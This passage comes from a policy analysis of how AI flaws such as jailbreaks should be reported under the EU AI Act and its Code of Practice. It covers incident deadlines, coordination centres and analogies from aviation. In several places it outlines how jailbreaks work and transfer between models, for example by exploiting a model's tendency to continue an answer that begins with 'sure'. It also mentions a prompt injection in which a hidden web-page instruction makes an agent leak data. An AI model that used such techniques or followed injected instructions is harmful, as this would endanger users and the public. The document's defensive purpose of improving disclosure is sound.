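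Most of these proposals ask developers and researchers to act voluntarily. The paper also urges governments to explore disclosure frameworks for providers of general-purpose AI and, when buying AI systems, to prioritise those that third parties have evaluated, according to a co-author, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

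### What incident reporting misses

Those who favour a separate system would keep incident reporting, but they argue that it serves a different purpose. FLARE-AI accepts incident reports, and Longpre and colleagues cite the AI Act's incident rules for high-risk systems as a reason to build better infrastructure.

The obvious difference is timing. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories must send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. For the nerve-agent jailbreak, this period would begin only once someone had been hurt. In its draft guidance on the separate rules for high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act has no reporting duty for incidents that are not serious.

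The provider also has to notice the problem and file the report, although the researcher who found it may know more. The researcher knows the exact wording of the prompt, how often it works and which other models it affects. A provider may know none of this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some would rather not find out. They cite legal scholars who warned that a company's records of its models' risks could later help someone suing the company prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report because of it. Samwald and colleagues try to reduce this fear with a recital stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a voluntary code would not bind a court hearing a claim for damages.

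Each incident report also covers only one provider. Measure 9.2 requires a report to include details such as the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause, but not other companies' models with the same weakness. A signatory could mention those models when it recommends action to the authorities, if it knew about them and was willing to help its competitors.

The Code accounts for problems that spread between models, since a near miss involving "a similar model" can prompt a signatory to update its Model Report. But the Code does not commit the company that had the near miss to tell other companies. The AI Office could fill this gap, because signatories must take account of what it tells them when they identify risks, but it can only share information it has received.

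Finally, an incident report goes from a company to an authority, and the finder is not part of the exchange. Companies can promise finders a reply, but the Code does not call for it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 65% gave a concrete timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that did not mention AI.

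### Flaws that transfer, and finders with nobody to tell

The case for a coordination centre depends on how often a flaw in one company's model also exists in another's. If shared flaws were rare, separate reports to each company would be enough. According to Stanford HAI, Appel explains that flaws transfer between systems with similar training data or architectures.

Jailbreaks give the clearest evidence that flaws can carry over from one model to another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, compared how well attacks developed on one model worked on others. The best of them succeeded about 43% of the time on average. It exploits language models' shared tendency to continue an answer the way it began, so a model that starts with a word like "sure" tends to comply. At that rate, a company cannot assume that a jailbreak found on a rival's model will work on its own, but it has good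 reason to check. The survey also warns that weaker models with poorer safeguards are at greater risk from attacks developed on advanced ones. The developers of those weaker models would therefore gain most from hearing about other companies' flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add evidence on how easy jailbreaks are to find. Research by one of them combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. They call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on many kinds of harmful request, whereas Longpre's talk uses the word for one that works on many companies' models. Their result is therefore evidence of how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, and weaker evidence of whether jailbreaks transfer between companies' models. The research found these jailbreaks in only two of the four models, which suggests that safeguards still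 differ considerably between companies.

According to Longpre, people who find such flaws tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to report them, email one company, or post about them on social media before somebody else does. All three responses leave other affected companies exposed, and a public post also alerts attackers.

Work on FLARE-AI supports this view. Several researchers who had found flaws affecting more than one developer asked the FLARE-AI team where to report them, and often learned that they had to use several systems with different requirements. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Many researchers did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models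 could plausibly have the same weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated in their launch post, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that a researcher might need a day or more to fill in the forms for a dozen organisations.

This evidence comes from people who were building a reporting system and had reason to think one was needed. A more independent study by Piao and colleagues points the same way. It found that 36% of the 264 companies had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that develop models did better, as 8% lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI, so the overall figures overstate the nerve-agent researcher's difficulty. But that researcher has found a jailbreak, and only three of the 11 company policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them.

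Barton-Cooper's experience closely resembles the hypothetical case. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, at the email address the company gives for problems with its models. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and the Act's duties for the most capable models had by then applied for two months. The company may have fixed the problem, but he had no way to know and no other body to ask.

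In their 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave name OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which researchers must apply to join and which require a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements do not make clear whether a participant may tell another company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. This could make the transfer problem worse, since researchers who follow the official procedure may be unable to warn anyone else.

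Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks in cybersecurity shows that companies can avoid this. Anyone may submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only Claude Fable 5. Companies can also warn each other through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. The agreement doesn't help developers outside the Forum or give outside researchers anywhere to send a report.

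A first version of the coordination centre now exists, built around FLARE-AI, which lets reporters send one report to several recipients, including CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This provides much of what the 2025 paper proposed, but on a small scale. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI cannot make a company respond, and they did not design it to file reports with the AI Office.

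### The proposals beside the Code

The final Code shares several ideas with the paper, but the third draft already contained most of them, so the overlap is weak evidence that the paper influenced the Code. The table compares the paper's proposals with the final text.

| Proposal of March 2025 | What the final Code has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A published disclosure policy | A public procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days | Taken up, though companies decide which flaws it covers |
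| A channel open to anyone, for any flaw | Reporting channels as an example of monitoring, and a firmer promise for security issues | Taken up in part |
| Bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws | Bounties as an example of monitoring, and a firmer promise for public-facing systems | Taken up in part |
| Safe harbour for everyone who follows the rules | A promise not to retaliate against evaluators whom the company has selected | Taken up in part |
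| A standard flaw report | A list of contents for a company's own report on a serious incident | Left out |
| Contact with the finder until the flaw is fixed | Nothing | Left out |
| A centre that passes flaws on to other developers | Incidents and near misses in similar models as a reason to reassess one's own | Left out |

The Code includes versions of the proposals that one company can carry out alone. It leaves out the shared form and the shared centre, which need companies to act together or somebody else to organise them, partly because each signatory makes its commitments for itself. In a recital on cooperation, Samwald and colleagues mention agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk. Signatories that wanted to fund a coordination centre could cite this in support, but the Code doesn't require them to fund one.

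The lack of a reporting form matters less than the lack of a reporting centre. Anyone can publish a form, as FLARE-AI does, and a researcher can send a completed copy to a company that has never heard of the form. But a centre is useful only if developers agree to receive its reports and act on them.

### Whether flaws can be triaged like software bugs

Critics of the idea doubt that methods from software security suit AI flaws. Software teams can triage bugs, or sort them by urgency, because the facts are usually clear. They can establish whether a bug lets an attacker read other customers' files, for example, and anybody can check that the company has fixed it. But whether a model's answer is harmful, biased or just unhelpful is often a matter of judgement. The answer may also change from one attempt to the next, and training the model to avoid it may make the model worse at something else.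 If every complaint of this kind counts as a flaw, companies could receive thousands of reports that they can neither verify nor fix.

Piao and colleagues found that companies give similar reasons when they refuse such reports. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta says that some AI flaws cannot be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI says that some cannot be fixed directly. Skyscanner considers some reported behaviour acceptable for a language model.

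*FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, concedes that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves choices about how AI ought to behave, and that others may dispute its categories. Its own sample report, for example, describes how a researcher worked out part of the internal structure of OpenAI models through the company's public API. The report is marked as a case in which real-world harm has already occurred, but someone else could fairly call it a vulnerability that has harmed no one.

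They reply that good reports make the judgement easier. Including statistics addresses reproducibility, because a company can check a claim that a jailbreak works 60 times in 100 even if it cannot predict any single answer. Naming the policy that the behaviour violates gives both sides a standard to argue about, often one the company wrote. Longpre and colleagues also separated harm to individuals from harm to society after academic researchers pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions.

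They also point to a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received documents explaining what the models were for and what was in scope, submitted statistical evidence of flaws, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that people can judge such reports in an organised way, but not that companies would accept an outside panel's verdict on their own products, which is harder.

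Some companies already triage AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, and 20 of them used the same severity levels and rewards as for ordinary software bugs. Most of the flaws that companies readily accept, such as access to other customers' data, resemble familiar security problems. The finding is therefore better evidence that companies can triage prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email or web page, than that they can triage biased advice. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, drawn up with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that jailbreaks need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of them using only a few examples.

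The objection is therefore weak for the nerve-agent jailbreak. All four models normally refuse the request, so their developers have already decided that the answer is unacceptable, and a chemist can tell whether the instructions would work. The objection is much stronger for the Polish medical advice. Doctors may disagree about which answers are worse and by how much, and no company has promised equally good advice in every language. But a company can accept a report without knowing how serious the flaw is, and it may learn that dozens of other people have noticed the same thing. If it refuses such reports at the outset, nobody counts them.

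## The view that mandatory reporting should stay tied to serious harm

Companies can accept and count reports of flaws without a law that makes them pass those reports to a regulator. Someone who wants legal duties to apply only to serious incidents, meaning a death or comparable harm, can therefore still agree that the four developers should fix the nerve-agent jailbreak and that each should run a good channel for receiving such reports.

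### Who has argued for it

Microsoft came closest to stating the whole position in writing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* called for removing near misses from incident reports. The paper is unsigned, but the Lobbyregister entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists it among the papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary filed, and shows that the company sent it to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

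Besides its legal objection, Microsoft argued that companies have finite resources for responding to incidents and should allocate them according to risk. Its proposed amendment was milder than its main demand, since it would have kept reporting mandatory for confirmed serious incidents and made other reporting voluntary. Microsoft also favoured voluntary arrangements such as responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

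Several unnamed model providers took a similar position in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google's German subsidiary filed, according to the Lobbyregister entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The providers wanted the Code to make clear that companies need only enough resources "to investigate a reasonable suspicion of their model's involvement in a serious incident". The final Code is close to this and stricter than Microsoft wanted. A signatory must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, so it cannot wait for confirmation.

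Trade associations mostly complained about the amount of paperwork. Ten of them, including the Business Software Alliance and CCIA Europe, signed EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), which objected to "complex notification and reporting requirements" that went beyond the Act. The Federation of German Industries called the reporting burdens costly in BDI's *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Twelve digital associations made much the same complaint in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. These complaints are weak evidence of views on reporting thresholds, because a company can dislike paperwork without having a view on whether near misses should be reported.

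### What the Code can add to Article 55

The legal argument is that Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents, and a code for showing compliance with it cannot create new duties. The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, argued in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Act already reflects a democratically agreed balance of interests, so anyone who wants to add to it should go through the legislative procedure.

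Google's German subsidiary made a related complaint in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper it sent to the finance ministry in February 2025. It objected that the draft revived ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". But its examples concerned copyright, disclosure and outside risk assessments, so the paper provides little support for this view of incident reporting.

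The argument against a general duty to report flaws is strong. If independent experts could turn "serious incidents" into "flaws" by drafting a voluntary code, the wording of Article 55 would do little to limit the reporting duty. Such a duty would also bind only the companies that chose to sign, and the ten associations had already warned that an overreaching Code would deter companies from signing. A flaw duty for every provider would require an amendment to the Act. Legislators reopened the Act in July 2026 but left Article 55 unchanged. They were trying to lighten the rules, so this was hardly a considered rejection of flaw reporting, but it suggests that a new duty would be difficult to adopt.

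The argument is weaker when applied to flaw information in general. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and signatories' Model Reports are based on that duty. Under Measure 7.3, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, signatories already describe the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The Code can therefore call for information about weaknesses as part of risk assessment, even if it cannot extend the incident duty to cover them.

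### How other industries set the threshold

The best evidence for a harm threshold comes from outside AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives the reports, the type of incident, how far the danger has developed, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does next.

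A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. Some systems exist to help people learn from accidents and prevent more of them, while others exist to hold someone accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest building separate systems if policymakers want both.

Their scheme divides the development of danger into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm. A hazard is a condition in the system itself, and a situation arises once that condition meets the outside world. They class the first two stages as "issues", or flaws, and the last two as incidents. The nerve-agent jailbreak works on models already available to the public, so it has probably reached the second stage.

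Their examples show how the threshold tends to vary with compulsion:

| Reporting system | Who reports to whom | What they report | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accident rules | Airlines to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator | Certain accidents and collisions | Yes |
| Hospital rules | Hospitals to state agencies | Severe incidents | Yes |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Aviation workers to NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Safety problems, including near misses | No |
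| Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) | Railway workers to NASA | Close calls | No |

Legal duties generally cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Microsoft's proposed amendment would have given the Code the same arrangement.

Mandates of this kind can work. Wei and Heim cite a study that found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints about identity theft, on average, where American companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The threat of exposure may have made the companies more careful.

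Wei and Heim's remarks on the EU concern Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, rather than Article 55 or the Code. They describe the Act as a step towards the mandates that have had some success elsewhere, but they find its definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous. They also note that a single EU duty covers both safety harms and violations of rights, which most of the systems they reviewed handle separately. Both criticisms also apply to general-purpose models, which fall under the same definition. They see merit in letting companies send a short first report and complete it later. The Code takes this approach too, with signatories updating the AI Office at least every four weeks and sending a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

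### The cost of reading the reports

A harm threshold greatly reduces the number of reports a regulator has to read. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times as common as harm. If that highest ratio held for AI, 20 serious incidents a year would come with 6,000 near misses, and there could be even more flaws that had not led to anything. The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit could look closely at 20 reports, but hardly at 6,000.

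Software bug bounties can attract many bad reports when sending one takes almost no effort. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software runs in a vast number of devices, received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that July that about a fifth of the year's reports were worthless text written by AI, and that only about one in 20 identified a real vulnerability. At that rate, the team received a report of a real vulnerability about once every ten weeks. Three or four people had to look at every report sent in. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

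Curl is only one small project, and its experience applies to some proposals better than others. It ran an open inbox with cash prizes, which attracted people who hoped to be paid for a guess. If the AI Act required providers to report flaws, the providers would sort the submissions first, and they have far more money than curl. An AI Office inbox open to anyone would be more exposed to bad reports, though it would not have to pay for them. Curl responded to the problem by ending the payments and continuing to accept reports. AI models have also become much better at finding real bugs, so recipients may increasingly face too many valid reports instead of too many false ones, which would still take up their time.

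Companies also exploit vague thresholds. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, unsure which documents about safety defects they had to hand over, denied that defects existed or gave the regulator confusing answers. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Some state laws excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed this loophole.

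"Serious harm" is clearer than "flaw", but still not very clear. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks and other market participants, commented on the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems in its *Consultation Response* (2025). It found the treatment of indirect causes confusing without numerical criteria. It asked for objective criteria for when a violation of rights counts as large-scale, and for companies to report an incident only once when several EU laws cover it. If banks, which have long experience of regulation, struggle with these terms, a duty to report every flaw would be much harder to apply.

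### Files of working jailbreaks

A report of an unfixed jailbreak can show someone how to cause a death, whereas a report of a death describes harm that has already happened. A regulator that collected these jailbreak reports from every provider would hold many methods for getting dangerous help from leading models. Spies and criminals would want the reports, and one breach could expose them all.

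Industry feedback on the drafts raised similar worries about other documents. In that feedback, eco feared that detailed transparency requirements could help malicious actors find vulnerabilities in models, and the providers' joint paper warned of "information hazards" in technical documentation. Wei and Heim address the problem more directly, arguing that sharing information about security vulnerabilities, and perhaps about AI misuse, carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. They add that a security hole can be patched, but a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. A jailbreak described in a filed report might therefore stay useful to an attacker for longer than an ordinary software exploit.

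This is a serious concern for the nerve-agent wording, and Samwald and colleagues allowed for something similar by letting a signatory delay an evaluator's publication beyond the usual 30 business days if disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. But the concern is mostly about what a report contains. A company could tell the AI Office which model was affected, what kind of help it gave and how often the jailbreak worked, and withhold the wording. A harm threshold would make the collection smaller but wouldn't remove the danger, since a signatory's account of a serious incident has to include the inputs that produced the harmful output.

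### Whether a narrow duty makes companies more candid

Companies may also report more frankly if they have less to fear from doing so. This is the idea behind recital (j) of the Code, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A duty to report flaws would create more of the records that companies fear could be used against them in court, and they might respond by looking less hard for flaws or by describing them as vaguely as possible.

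The recital offers little protection because it covers only serious incidents and does not stop the AI Office from using a report when it considers a fine. ASRS protects reporters much more. NASA removes identifying details from reports, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim found general agreement in the research literature that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment, because no harm has occurred.

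This suggests that candour depends more on who receives a report, and what they may do with it, than on the reporting threshold. The AI Office can fine providers, so it is poorly placed to get frank accounts of harmless flaws from them. A body without that power, such as the coordinators at CERT/CC who work with FLARE-AI, would probably be told more. Supporters of a narrow duty can accept sending flaw reports to such a body, since the AI Office would then handle only serious incidents.

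### Near misses in aviation and rail

Critics of the harm threshold point out that serious accidents are too rare to learn enough from. Aviation manages to collect near misses on a large scale. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim report that it regularly issues hazard warnings and has uncovered information that no other source had, and they call it the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a non-regulator. Nuclear power, energy, chemicals and construction also have near-miss systems.

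A large volume of reports is manageable if somebody pays to sort them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of incidents such as chemical spills and train accidents in one place and passes each to the responsible agency. Reports from several kinds of people also fill gaps. One study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

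The AI industry might not be able to copy this success. C3RS, a railway reporting system modelled on ASRS, also used NASA as the neutral recipient, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener, because these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. If the AI Office were as close to the companies it supervises as the FAA is to airlines, the relationship might also look like regulatory capture.

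The people who file aviation safety reports are also mostly insiders, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, whose employers and regulator have agreed to the system. Wei and Heim note that only outside experts and red-teamers may be able to discover some AI hazards, and that they may need a separate reporting system from the one for ordinary users. They also warn that product complaints could overwhelm a system for reporting flaws. A near-miss programme modelled on ASRS would therefore still need a way to accept the nerve-agent researcher's report.

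The aviation example shows that harmless events are not too numerous to collect. It is much weaker support for a legal duty to report them, because ASRS is voluntary and owes much of its success to that. Wei and Heim think that compulsory reports alone may not be enough for learning, and that voluntary channels open to both companies and outsiders could fill the gap. On this evidence, the case for limiting compulsory reports to serious harm is fairly good, provided that the voluntary channels exist.

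The case is weakest on whether companies would provide them without being made to. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10%, so it makes sense for reports to go to companies first. But the providers behind the joint paper also asked that external assessors not be allowed to publish their results. A researcher who can neither publish nor go to an authority has little leverage over a company that ignores the report.

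A law could deal with this without requiring companies to report every flaw. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to give users a way to report problems. A similar rule in the EU would not add to the reports the AI Office receives, but it would give the nerve-agent researcher, a paying user of all four models, somewhere to send the wording.

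## Whether a flaw that has harmed no one must be reported

Article 55 does not oblige a company that has received the nerve-agent wording to tell the AI Office about it, since nobody has come to harm. Signatories of the Code, however, must keep the AI Office informed about why they consider each model's risks acceptable, and a good enough jailbreak can undermine that explanation.

### What counts as a serious incident

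Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full, sets two requirements. There must be "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and it must lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, or property or the environment. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

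Almost any flaw could satisfy the first part. The Act does not define "incident", but the Commission's draft describes a malfunction as any failure to perform as intended or to match the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. In this sense, a model malfunctions if clever wording gets it to explain a nerve agent when it would normally refuse, or if it gives worse medical advice in Polish than in other languages.

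What a company has to report therefore depends almost entirely on the required result. The Commission defends this in the draft as a filter, without which authorities could receive a flow of information that requires no action from them.

The words "AI system" in the definition cause a separate difficulty. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, while Article 55 binds the companies that provide the models inside such products. A provider that took the definition literally might argue that it had nothing to report when another company's product, built on its model, caused a death. This argument is hard to sustain because, under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals are not binding as articles are, but they help courts interpret the articles, and on the literal reading the duty in Article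 55 would cover very little. Measure 9.3 of the Code likewise depends on whether the involvement of a signatory's model led to the harm.

The recital also covers harm during a model's development, before the public can use it. It extends the duty from systems to models, but because its verb is "causes", it does not cover the mere risk of harm.

### How far "directly or indirectly" reaches

A model usually causes harm indirectly, when a person acts on its answer. Under the Commission's draft, a malfunction still counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one of the draft's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient is harmed by the wrong treatment.

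The same test would apply to a poisoner who got instructions from a chatbot. The test concerns what led to this particular poisoning, and the poisoner used this company's model, so the company would have a weak argument if it replied that three other models would have given the same instructions. It would have a better case if the poisoner was a trained chemist who already had a working method and only asked the chatbot to check it.

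The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Jailbreaking can hardly be unexpected for a signatory, since Samwald and colleagues ask for safeguards that withstand it. Harm that follows a jailbreak should therefore qualify, however long the chain of causes, but only if it has actually occurred.

All of this guidance concerns a different duty. In September 2025 the Commission published the draft and a reporting form for providers of high-risk AI systems, who must report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft expressly leaves out reports under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted this gap and advised companies subject to both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.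 That advice is sensible because both duties rely on Article 3(49), and the draft is the best available evidence of how the Commission reads it. But the guidance still appears to be a draft, and the Commission could interpret the same words differently for general-purpose models.

### What signatories report, and when

Article 55 sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay", as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. The Code supplies deadlines, but only for signatories. It also specifies what they must keep track of, document and report, to the best of their knowledge. Measure 9.2 has nine items:

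1. the start and end dates of the incident;
2. the harm and its victims;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the harmful outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
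9. patterns from post-market monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only items 1 to 7. Its deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (its parameters) | 5 days |
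| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. A company that never connects a poisoning with its chatbot never has to report it. An outside researcher who recognises the jailbreak in a news report and writes to the company may make it aware of the connection and so start the period, if someone there reads the message.

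Updates are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and only the final report, due within 60 days of its resolution, has to cover all nine items. Samwald and colleagues treat an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, but they set no time limit for this. A company that is slow to fix a jailbreak must therefore keep sending the AI Office a report every four weeks, which gives it a modest incentive to fix it sooner.

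These reports describe a flaw only as a cause of harm that has already happened. The description can also come late, because the circumvented safeguard belongs under item 8, which the first report may omit. The AI Office could learn within ten days that a model contributed to a death, but only weeks later which wording got past the model's safeguards. A short first report makes sense in an emergency, but if three other companies' models have the same flaw, a warning would be most useful during those weeks.

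The five-day category does not match the Act, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms listed in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own, so on a strict reading a breach must lead to one of those harms before anyone has to report it. A signatory might count stolen weights as serious harm to property. The Commission's draft only partly supports this. It takes economic impact into account, but it treats damage as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose, and a model still works after someone copies it. However, Measure 9.3 plainly attaches a deadline to the breach itself, and signatories have agreed to it.

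Commentators disagree about how far the duty extends. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed in 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### The Commission's template

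On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, with fields that follow Commitment 9 of the Code. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the form would promote consistent and transparent reporting.

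The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* covers the requirements, which are the Code's nine items. A company that lacks some of the information at first must record that fact. The Commission also repeats that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this to data-breach notification under EU data protection law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but it leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

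act legal expected the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, and it does not appear to have one. The separate form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have such a field, along with a space for the authority's reference number. This is a small defect, but one incident can produce a long series of reports, and somebody at the AI Office has to put them in order.

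*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the Commission's questions about dates. An incident's "end date" could be the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system. For a jailbreak these may be months apart, because the wording that made a poisoning possible can keep working long after the poisoning is over.

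For outside researchers, the bigger omission is that none of the nine items requires the company to say how it learned of the flaw or whether anyone had warned it. Suppose the nerve-agent researcher wrote to the company in March, received an automated reply, and read about a poisoning in June. The company could fill in every field truthfully without mentioning the message, unless it regarded the warning as part of the chain of events. Adding a question about when the company first heard of the flaw, and from whom, would show the AI Office which companies ignore reports and give companies a reason to read them.

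The form also doesn't suit voluntary reports of flaws that have harmed no one. A company that wanted to tell the AI Office about the researcher's jailbreak would have no harm or victims to enter.

The quality of item 8 will depend on how companies investigate. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observed that the Code's third draft asked for a root cause analysis without describing how to conduct one. The final Code lists what the analysis should cover but still gives no method. Ezell and colleagues suggest looking for causes in the system, such as its training data, in its circumstances, such as the inputs it received, and in the model's own errors of understanding or decision. They show that one failure can have several kinds of cause. If a hidden instruction on a web page gets an AI agent to leak private data, the causes include both the page and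 the developer's failure to screen what the agent reads. A report that blamed a poisoning entirely on the poisoner's prompt could be accurate, but the AI Office would learn little from it about the weakness that the next poisoner could use.

### Where near misses fit

The Code uses near misses in several ways, but it never requires a signatory to report one on its own. Under Measure 2.1, signatories consider information about near misses when they list the systemic risks a model could pose. Under Measure 1.3, a near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable is a reason to review the Framework, the document that describes how the company manages systemic risks. Measure 7.6 lists near misses as an example of a reason to update a Model Report. Item 9 covers near-miss data, but only as background to a serious incident that has already occurred.

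These uses keep most of the information inside the company. Under Measure 1.4, the company sends the AI Office its Framework and any update within five business days of approving them. If the company reviews its Framework after a near miss and decides not to change it, the Code does not require it to send the AI Office the review.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how international aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle, while the Basel II framework for banks treats data on near misses as an input to a bank's management of its own risks. The Code is much closer to the banking approach. That approach is reasonable for a company that looks hard for its own weaknesses, but it gives the AI Office little chance to notice that several companies have had the same near miss.

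The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The unused nerve-agent wording is hard to class as a near miss but fits "hazard" well, a term the Code does not have. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses among the field's open problems and found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses.

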